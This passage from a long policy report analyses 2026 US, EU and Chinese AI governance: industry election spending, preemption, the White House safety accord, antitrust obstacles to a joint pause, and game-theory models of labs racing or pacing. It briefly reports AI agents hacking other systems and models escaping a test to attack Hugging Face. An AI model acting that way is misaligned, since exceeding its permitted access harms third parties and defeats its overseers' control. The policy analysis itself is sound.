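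The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million to support him in the June Democratic primary, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him. Bores lost although his side spent almost twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future will probably still face a critic in that seat.

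After that, the industry mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost.

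*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) concludes that most of the money the AI and cryptocurrency industries put into competitive races backed losers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and credits anger over data centres with helping them. But with Democrats doing well overall, many of the losing Republicans the industries backed would have lost even without the AI companies' support, so their defeats are weaker evidence of a backlash than they seem.

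The money may also achieve more than election results show. Leading the Future copied a cryptocurrency group that built up a huge fund and used it against candidates who wanted to regulate the industry. If a member of Congress votes against a safety rule because she fears $10 million of hostile advertising, the group gets the vote it wanted without spending anything. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. But the threat depends on a reputation for winning, which the AI groups did not have after November. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

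Companies and executives also give directly to candidates, in much smaller amounts. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists $108,887 for Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 for Hakeem Jeffries, who led the Democrats. Donors who give almost the same amount to both are probably paying for access, so their gifts do little to explain why Johnson opposes a moratorium on AI.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

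States have passed most of the American laws on frontier AI. In response, the industry and the White House have asked Congress for preemption, a federal law that overrides state ones. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order's rationale was that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win against foreign rivals. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress.

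Later proposals to override state AI laws offered more in exchange. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a House bill that would override state laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

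By September, Senate negotiators were working on a much stricter bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state laws but also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

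There is a good argument for a single national law. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of state laws is costly, confusing and self-defeating. A small company that sells an AI hiring tool in fifty states might struggle with fifty sets of rules. The claim that state laws on frontier models threaten the American lead is less convincing, because these laws mostly require labs to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and Anthropic supported several of them while its revenue grew several times over.

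The length of a federal override also matters. Three years is a normal trial period in most industries, but in Gan's model a fast takeoff lasts 18 months. A weak federal law that overrode state laws for three years could therefore last through the entire period when stricter rules would be most useful.

### Johnson, Bessent and Trump on China

Amodei's September essay forced officials to say whether they would support a slower pace. On 15 September, Johnson said that a moratorium would make the US lose its advantage over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that labs should be accountable for what they create, but staying ahead of China was important. Qi quotes both from Reuters reports.

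The day after Johnson spoke, members of both parties urged House leaders to act on AI immediately, according to U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). So the fear of China had not ended the debate over AI legislation, even in the House.

Trump's position on AI varied. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

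The China argument is strongest against a halt that binds only American labs, which is the policy Johnson attacked. It is much weaker against safety tests that take a few weeks, which Bessent's version would allow. Amodei also takes the problem seriously, and told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to slow down.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

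- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
- An internal team that checks these controls and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- A committee of independent board members to oversee all of this.

Trump's voluntary AI safety accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

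Reactions differed even among the people most involved. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

Outside auditors could catch problems that a lab's own staff missed or played down. Although the accord is voluntary, it may also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, which might include a lab that publicly promises audits and then skips them. But the accord gives no lab a reason to slow down, as Gan's model suggests. Since the findings can stay secret, a lab's rivals also learn little about how careful it is.

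### What Europe delayed and what it kept

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for powerful general-purpose models and for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French lab Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that the Act threatened Europe's ability to compete.

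Those who wanted a delay to the EU's AI rules got most of what they asked for. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the rules on high-risk uses until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The same package reduced paperwork for medium-sized companies. Parliament and the member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026. Competitiveness was one reason for the delay, and another was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late.

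The rules for frontier models survived. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. By December, the Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after both companies disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other systems, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers these incidents.

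The fines depend on the previous year's turnover, which makes them small for a company growing this fast. Three per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue is $138 million, less than the company earned in a day in the third quarter of 2026. A fine in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue and could exceed $1 billion. The power to restrict sales is a much greater threat to a lab, although using it would also hurt European customers.

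Europe's choices fit Olson's theory rather well. Thousands of European companies use AI in ways that the Act calls high-risk, so they had a strong reason to ask for a delay. The frontier rules apply mainly to American labs, which have fewer political allies in Europe. The EU might have struggled much more to keep these rules if a company like OpenAI were European.

### Nvidia's profits and America's lead

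The interests of American AI companies can conflict with the national interest, although officials often talk as if what is good for one is good for the other. The dispute over selling chips to China is an example. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, and the Commerce Department relaxed its rules the next month.

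Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $30,000 and spends $10,000 making it. The government takes 25% of the price, or $7,500, and Nvidia keeps a profit of $12,500, so the US gains $20,000 before counting any harm to its security. If the stronger Chinese AI that the chip makes possible does $50,000 of harm to American interests, the country loses $30,000 on the sale. Nvidia still wants to make the sale because it bears none of that harm. The government's share does not solve this problem, and it gives the Treasury a reason to favor the sales too.

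Nvidia and its supporters reply that selling American chips to China does little harm and may even do some good. They argue that Chinese companies that can't buy American chips will buy from Huawei instead, and that Nvidia will lose money it could have spent on research. This argument is serious because Chinese chipmakers have gained so much of their home market since the export controls began.

American labs also have a stake in this dispute. The tighter chip limits that Amodei wants would hold back his Chinese competitors. And while chips are scarce, an American lab might pay less for a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China.

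Lobbying budgets do not explain which companies got what they wanted. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic alone spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026, but Nvidia had already secured its H200 sales by then. In November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad, less than two months after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sat beside Trump at the signing of the accord.

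The November rule and the June order that took Anthropic's newest models off the market also show that fear of China can produce regulation as well as prevent it. Both blocked sales by American companies for reasons of national security. But they limited who could use the technology and left the labs free to develop it as fast as they liked.

### The rules that passed anyway

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI despite commercial interests and the fear of falling behind. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported all three. The industry's influence is easier to see in what the laws contain than in whether they pass.

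In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency and caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. None of the three bills limits how fast a lab may work.

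Even without lobbying by companies, a governor could have preferred the weaker versions because the risks were still unclear. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He therefore supported transparency first, but now thinks the evidence justifies binding rules.

Voters went further than legislators in opposing data centres. Stan reports that they sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. Trump had said that the only reason to oppose data centres was to "end up being backwards and poor". Leading the Future had set up a separate group to defend data centres, but the group began advertising only in mid-October and spent $2.5 million.

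Those votes are strong evidence that well-funded companies can lose badly, at least where the people affected can see the harm, but weaker evidence of support for slowing frontier research. Opponents worry about electricity bills and water, and Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI. A company that loses a vote in one town can usually build in another. If enough towns refuse, compute will grow more slowly, but the owners of the remaining data centres will still decide how much compute goes to research.

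### Whether the labs want rules that protect them

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Some Chinese commentators make a similar charge. Li Yong, a trade researcher, told Qi that the companies' talk of slowing down was a way to protect the interests of capital and a face-saving excuse for firms whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

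Anthropic has asked for more regulation than most companies do. Amodei proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

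A compute threshold can spare small companies the testing costs they couldn't afford, which are the usual worry about such rules. If the tests cost $20 million per model, a lab that spends $2 billion developing a model would pay 1% more, while a start-up that spends $20 million would see its costs double. But a start-up that small would fall below any sensible threshold and pay nothing. California's SB 53 also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company trying to reach the frontier, the price of chips is a far bigger barrier than testing.

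It would also be odd for Anthropic to want a power to block releases if it cared only about profit. The company saw the effects of such a block in June. However, Amodei also asks for safeguards against political favouritism, which would protect Anthropic among others.

The charge is more convincing for open-weight models. Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a release as well as block it. Anthropic can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. A regulator who insisted on being able to reverse releases would therefore have to ban powerful open-weight models, the cheapest competition that Anthropic and OpenAI face. Anthropic would profit from the ban, though it might still be right because a dangerous model that nobody can recall is a real problem.

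A speed limit that slowed every lab by the same proportion would keep the leaders in front for longer, and a company that had just raised money to catch up would have good reason to object to it as unfair. Rules that tightened only as a lab approached the frontier would be fairer to newcomers, but they would also let less careful companies catch up.

Capture could also begin without any new law. The six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. The signatories include most of the best-resourced American labs and the leading chipmaker, but no start-ups or academic researchers. If Congress later wrote those standards into law, the biggest companies would have drafted the rules for everyone else.

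## When rivals could slow down together, and what stands in the way

Labs could slow down together without government involvement if each expected the others to do the same. That doesn't happen in Gan's model, where each lab picks a speed once and keeps it, so no lab can react to its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, and find that firms interested only in profit will sometimes slow down together.

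### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between zero and one, so a year of racing adds 1 to its capability, *A*. Safety methods can handle capability up to a threshold, which rises by *g* a year. Because *g* is less than one, a firm that races will eventually pass it. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm *i* with rival *j* earns profits at the rate

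exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ).

Here *α* measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and *β* how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that *α* is larger, so equal progress increases both firms' earnings. The firms ignore harm to other people, and would slow down more readily if they considered it.

A firm using the racing strategy always goes at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are. If they are level and below the threshold, they race up to it and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are level and already past the threshold, they pause until it catches up, unless the wait would be too long to be worthwhile. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader decides how far to go before stopping to wait.

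### Why a better joint outcome may not last

Suppose that the hazard is a constant *λ* anywhere above the threshold, and that two level firms start exactly on it. If both race, their profits grow by *α* − *β* a year. If both pace, profits grow by only *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no danger. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to yearly growth and brings a yearly hazard of losing everything. Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when

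*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

With *g* at 0.5 and *α* − *β* at 0.1, the cutoff is 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year.

That condition compares both firms racing with both firms pacing, but leaves out what one firm could earn by racing while the other paced. Suppose *α* is 0.3, *β* is 0.2, the hazard is 0.1 and firms discount future profits at 20% a year. If each firm had to choose one speed forever, the payoffs, in multiples of current yearly profit, would be as follows.

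| | Firm B paces | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A paces** | 6.7, 6.7 | 2.9, 10 |
| **Firm A races** | 10, 2.9 | 5, 5 |

The hazard is twice the cutoff, yet this is still a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that races alone builds a lead that keeps growing, which it values more than safety.

Fudenberg and Koh's firms can avoid a race because each can change its choice later. If A starts to race, B sees it and races too, so A can expect about 5 instead of 10. That makes pacing stable at any hazard of 0.05 or more. But racing can be stable at the same hazard, because a firm may gain nothing by holding back if its rival will race regardless. Racing stops being stable only when the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.15 here.

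| Yearly hazard | Is racing stable? | Is pacing stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Yes | No |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.15 | No | Yes |

In the middle row, the firms are in an assurance game, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a small loss is enough to keep the race going. If a firm with a small lead slowed to the safe speed while its rival kept racing, then resumed racing once the rival caught up, it would earn 1.5% less than by racing throughout, so it doesn't slow down.

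Cooperation can also be bad for the public. Under some conditions, both firms would earn more by taking turns racing past the threshold than by keeping to a safe pace.

### How dangerous, how profitable and how late

In this example, labs' choice to pace or race depends heavily on how much risk they believe there is. Gan assumes a 75% risk over an 18-month takeoff, which is equivalent to an average hazard of about 0.92 a year, and labs that believed this would pace. A 10% risk over the same period averages 0.07 a year, which puts labs in the middle row. At a 5% risk, which averages 0.03 a year, they would race.

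Setting *α* − *β* at 0.1 favors restraint, because it assumes that a year of full-speed progress by both firms raises their profits by only about 10%. If profits doubled instead, the lower cutoff would be about 0.35. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas can't describe such rapid growth unless firms discount the future even faster. But AI revenue has recently more than doubled in a year, and a lab that expects this to continue has much more to gain by racing.

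Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.06, because firms that kept to the threshold would give up less growth. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs respond to better safety research by speeding up, which offsets some of the benefit.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold keeps rising at the same rate even if both firms stop. Amodei gives a reason to doubt this. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because AI models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He considers current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. If safety research needs capable models, a slowdown is most useful once such models exist and before they become too dangerous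 to study.

If rival firms wait too long to pause, pausing can become unprofitable even for both firms together. With the numbers in the payoff table, two evenly matched firms would pause if they were less than about 1.2 years of full-speed progress past the threshold. Beyond that point they would rather race, because the pause would have to last more than 2.3 years and the danger would continue throughout.

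The model also has only two firms. The danger depends on whichever firm is further ahead, so a third lab that kept racing could undo the restraint of the other two.

### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

Labs use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice a speed-up for months. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that the rival sees the capability only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds. It then keeps that lead, because both firms have the same top speed.

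With a constant hazard, a firm that starts racing in secret can expect

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−*aL*))/*a* + e^(−*aL*)/*b*,

where *r* is the discount rate, *a* = *r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ* and *b* = *r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*. The first term is its profit while the rival still paces, and the second is its profit once both race. Pacing lasts only if *B*(*L*) is no more than the payoff from joint pacing, which is 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)), or 6.7 in the example.

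The table gives the longest lag at which pacing is still stable, with *g* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.2. In the middle column, a year of a firm's own progress raises its profits by 35% and a year of its rival's lowers them by 18%, as in the payoff table. In the last column, where being ahead matters much more, a year of a firm's own progress triples its profits and a year of its rival's cuts them by 63%.

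| Yearly hazard | Longest lag, *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2 | Longest lag, *α* = 1.1 and *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | None |
| 0.06 | 8 months | 7 weeks |
| 0.10 | 4 years | 7 months |

The two columns have the same value of *α* − *β*, so the gain from joint pacing is the same in both, and only the temptation to cheat differs. For pacing to hold, labs that compete hard for the same customers would need to learn of a rival's speed-up within weeks or months. But if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable however long detection takes, because even a lab that sped up undetected would lose more from the danger than it gained from its lead.

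### What antitrust law forbids

Unlike the firms in the model, real labs would have to talk to each other to agree on what counts as a safe speed, and those talks could break the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, including most agreements to limit output.

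In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a joint pause could fall into that category, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. He examines a scheme by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs then pause work on similar models until they meet agreed safety standards. The legal risk depends on how the labs commit to the scheme.

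| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's products |
| The labs sign an agreement with each other | High, because a court might condemn it automatically |

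The features that make a pause credible also make it risky under antitrust law. If labs promise to notify each other, inspect each other and punish cheating, they create good evidence of an agreement. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a lab's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation and triple damages.

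The first lawsuit came less than three months after Felstead's article. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four people with paid AI subscriptions sued the companies on 18 September, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. Much of their evidence is public, including the essay Amodei published on 12 September and the favourable responses that day from Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

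The subscribers accept that a lab may slow down by itself, and they don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation. Their case looks weak on the public evidence, because the executives endorsed a proposal but did not decide how fast any lab would go. However, the case shows why a promise by federal officials not to prosecute would give labs only limited protection, since customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

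### The request for a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the problem and used his essay to ask the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting work. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration used "moat-digging" to mean that the companies wanted to protect themselves from new competitors.

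Some officials had been hostile to an antitrust exemption from the start. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, noted that he was giving a personal opinion. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. But other senators had worked earlier in the year on a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

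Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed their own structure for safety talks. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) supported a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. The lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more legal room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

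Most of the antitrust experts whose replies appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took a position between these, opposing a formal exemption but wanting guidance from the agencies. One suggested that labs ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Another thought a standard-setting body could work under existing law. A third objected to letting officials trade off competition against safety, because it would encourage them to excuse other restraints on competition for other social goals. The Justice Department and the FTC are already revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

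Guidance would probably be enough for labs that want to share incident reports or agree on how to test models. It would be less reassuring for labs that want to agree on a maximum speed, which is much closer to the limits on output that courts condemn. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that orders labs to stop at certain capabilities. Antitrust law, a serious obstacle to a private deal between labs, would hardly hinder this, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. But Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

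### Checking what a rival is doing

A common rule needs a way to catch labs that break it. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) describe the science of verification as "nascent" and say it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. The labs would also have to agree on what to measure.

Amodei's main answer is evaluators embedded in labs with employee-like access. They would examine a lab's training methods as well as its finished products, check that it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Fudenberg and Koh think evaluators could sustain pacing by revealing internal progress earlier, which shortens the lag in their model.

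That benefit depends on rivals learning what the evaluators find, which the White House accord apparently doesn't require. An evaluator could report whether a lab had stayed within an agreed limit without publishing the lab's research methods. A small team might still miss a project that a lab hid, so evaluators would work better alongside some check on compute.

Advanced chips are physical objects, and large data centres use a lot of electricity, so an inspector can estimate how much compute a lab has. Finding out how the lab uses that compute is harder. In Dean and Larsen's example, a paced lab that spends 20% of its compute on capability research and an unrestrained one that spends 66% could have the same chips and the same electricity bill. To tell them apart, an inspector would need records of the jobs running on the chips, or hardware that reports those jobs.

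Large-scale cheating would be hard to hide. To raise research's share of its compute from 20% to 66%, the paced lab would have to take over almost all the compute that serves its customers, who would notice. It could more easily hide a smaller fraud, such as using an extra 5% of its compute for research while claiming that it served customers. This would give the lab a quarter more compute for research. Under the square-root rule that fits Parrack's estimates, it would then work about 12% faster and gain around six weeks on an honest rival each year. That gain may be tolerable if inspectors catch the fraud within a year or two.

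### The dispute over perplexity

Even perfect records of compute would not show improvements in algorithms, which let a lab do more with the same chips. OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, reflects at least some of that progress. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.3 in this case. A better model with a perplexity of 8 would have a loss of about 2.1.

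Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed basing the labs' shared limits on loss and other measurements. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, said on social media that perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because greater efficiency accounts for so much of recent progress.

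Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants. Loss is measured before that stage, so a lab could stop at the limit and keep improving its product.

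Ivanov estimated the size of that gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on an index of many tests rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the leading labs' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. An 18-month takeoff would then last about 35 months, with a range of 24 to 51. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading labs, which would have a strong incentive to put more effort into later training if a cap closed off other routes.

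A limit that halved the speed of progress would still be worth having. Kaplan's objections are a good reason to combine perplexity with tests of finished models, and Pachocki had already proposed using other measurements. The two companies seem to disagree mainly about how much weight to give perplexity. By publishing their curves, they have given each other a little of the information that firms in the model need. But they chose what to publish, and neither can confirm the other's figures without an independent check.

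### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, regardless of what its rivals did. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to a November report in The Next Web. In June it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

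OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company loosen its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic's offer resembles the strategy that keeps Fudenberg and Koh's firms pacing, in which each slows down only as long as the other does. A condition like this can protect a slowdown that has already begun, but it is much less useful for starting one, because if every lab promised to pause once the others had, they could all keep racing without breaking their word. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this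 was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

A unilateral commitment can break that deadlock, so Anthropic gave up one way to start a slowdown when it dropped its commitment. But a promise that a lab would abandon under pressure does little to reassure rivals, and a pause that only let a less careful lab take the lead might not make anyone safer.

OpenAI's condition is more worrying because one careless rival can trigger it. If each of OpenAI's four main American competitors had an independent 10% chance each year of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 34%. OpenAI could then lower its own standards, which might encourage the next lab to do the same. The clause can be reasonable if the careless release has already created the danger and OpenAI's safeguards no longer prevent it. But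 a second unsafe system usually adds some danger, and OpenAI itself would judge how much.

So far, these conditions have served more as an excuse for not showing restraint than as a way to sustain it. Anthropic has not yet had to give anything up under its offer, because nobody has built a system that could show it that its rivals had stopped. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Its offer would be more convincing if it named the rivals that had to slow down and the evidence Anthropic would accept.

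A lab's actions before its rivals move are better evidence of its intentions. Anthropic adopted its six-week delay and 14-day waiting period without any promise from a competitor. Amodei wants the law to make every lab wait four to six times as long, so Anthropic seems willing to do much more if its rivals must too.

### A first test between Washington and Beijing

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Those countries would find it harder to slow down together than two American labs would. Neither is likely to give foreign inspectors the same access to its labs that employees have, each could hide a military project for a long time, and no court could enforce a deal between them.

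The US and China have begun with measures much smaller than a joint slowdown. In September 2026 the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Amodei welcomed the channel, calling it a hotline. Neither measure limits how fast anyone may develop AI. That same month, China's government had rejected the American companies' call to slow down.

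A second summit, in Shenzhen in November, produced little more in public. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

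An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. A quick and credible explanation could stop it from retaliating.

The channel might also change what each government believes about the danger. Singer expects that China's position could shift as its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. A report from Washington would be less persuasive, since many in China suspect that American warnings are meant to hold the country back. It would be much harder to dismiss if it included enough technical detail for Chinese researchers to reproduce the problem. In the example above, only racing is stable when a government estimates the hazard at 0.03 a year, but pacing becomes possible if it raises that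 estimate to 0.07. Likewise, in the moratorium model for states, a joint pause is possible only if both governments think a catastrophe would be bad enough.

Washington and Beijing both have reasons to keep quiet about an AI accident. Reporting one would be embarrassing, and it could reveal what a country's models can do and how poorly it controls them. But it would reveal much less than letting foreign inspectors examine a data centre, so if the two governments don't report serious incidents to each other, they are unlikely to accept the inspections that a joint slowdown would need.

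## Technologies held back despite their commercial value

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas lists dozens of promising technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the nuclear weapons programmes that states have started or considered. He thinks many people are too pessimistic about whether competing companies and countries would ever hold back a technology as valuable as AI.

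Genetic engineering, ozone-depleting chemicals and genetically modified crops were all restricted even though some people expected to make money from them. Examining these cases in detail reveals more about why restraint worked than listing examples does.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg's at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Other scientists were alarmed, and Mertz dropped the experiment.

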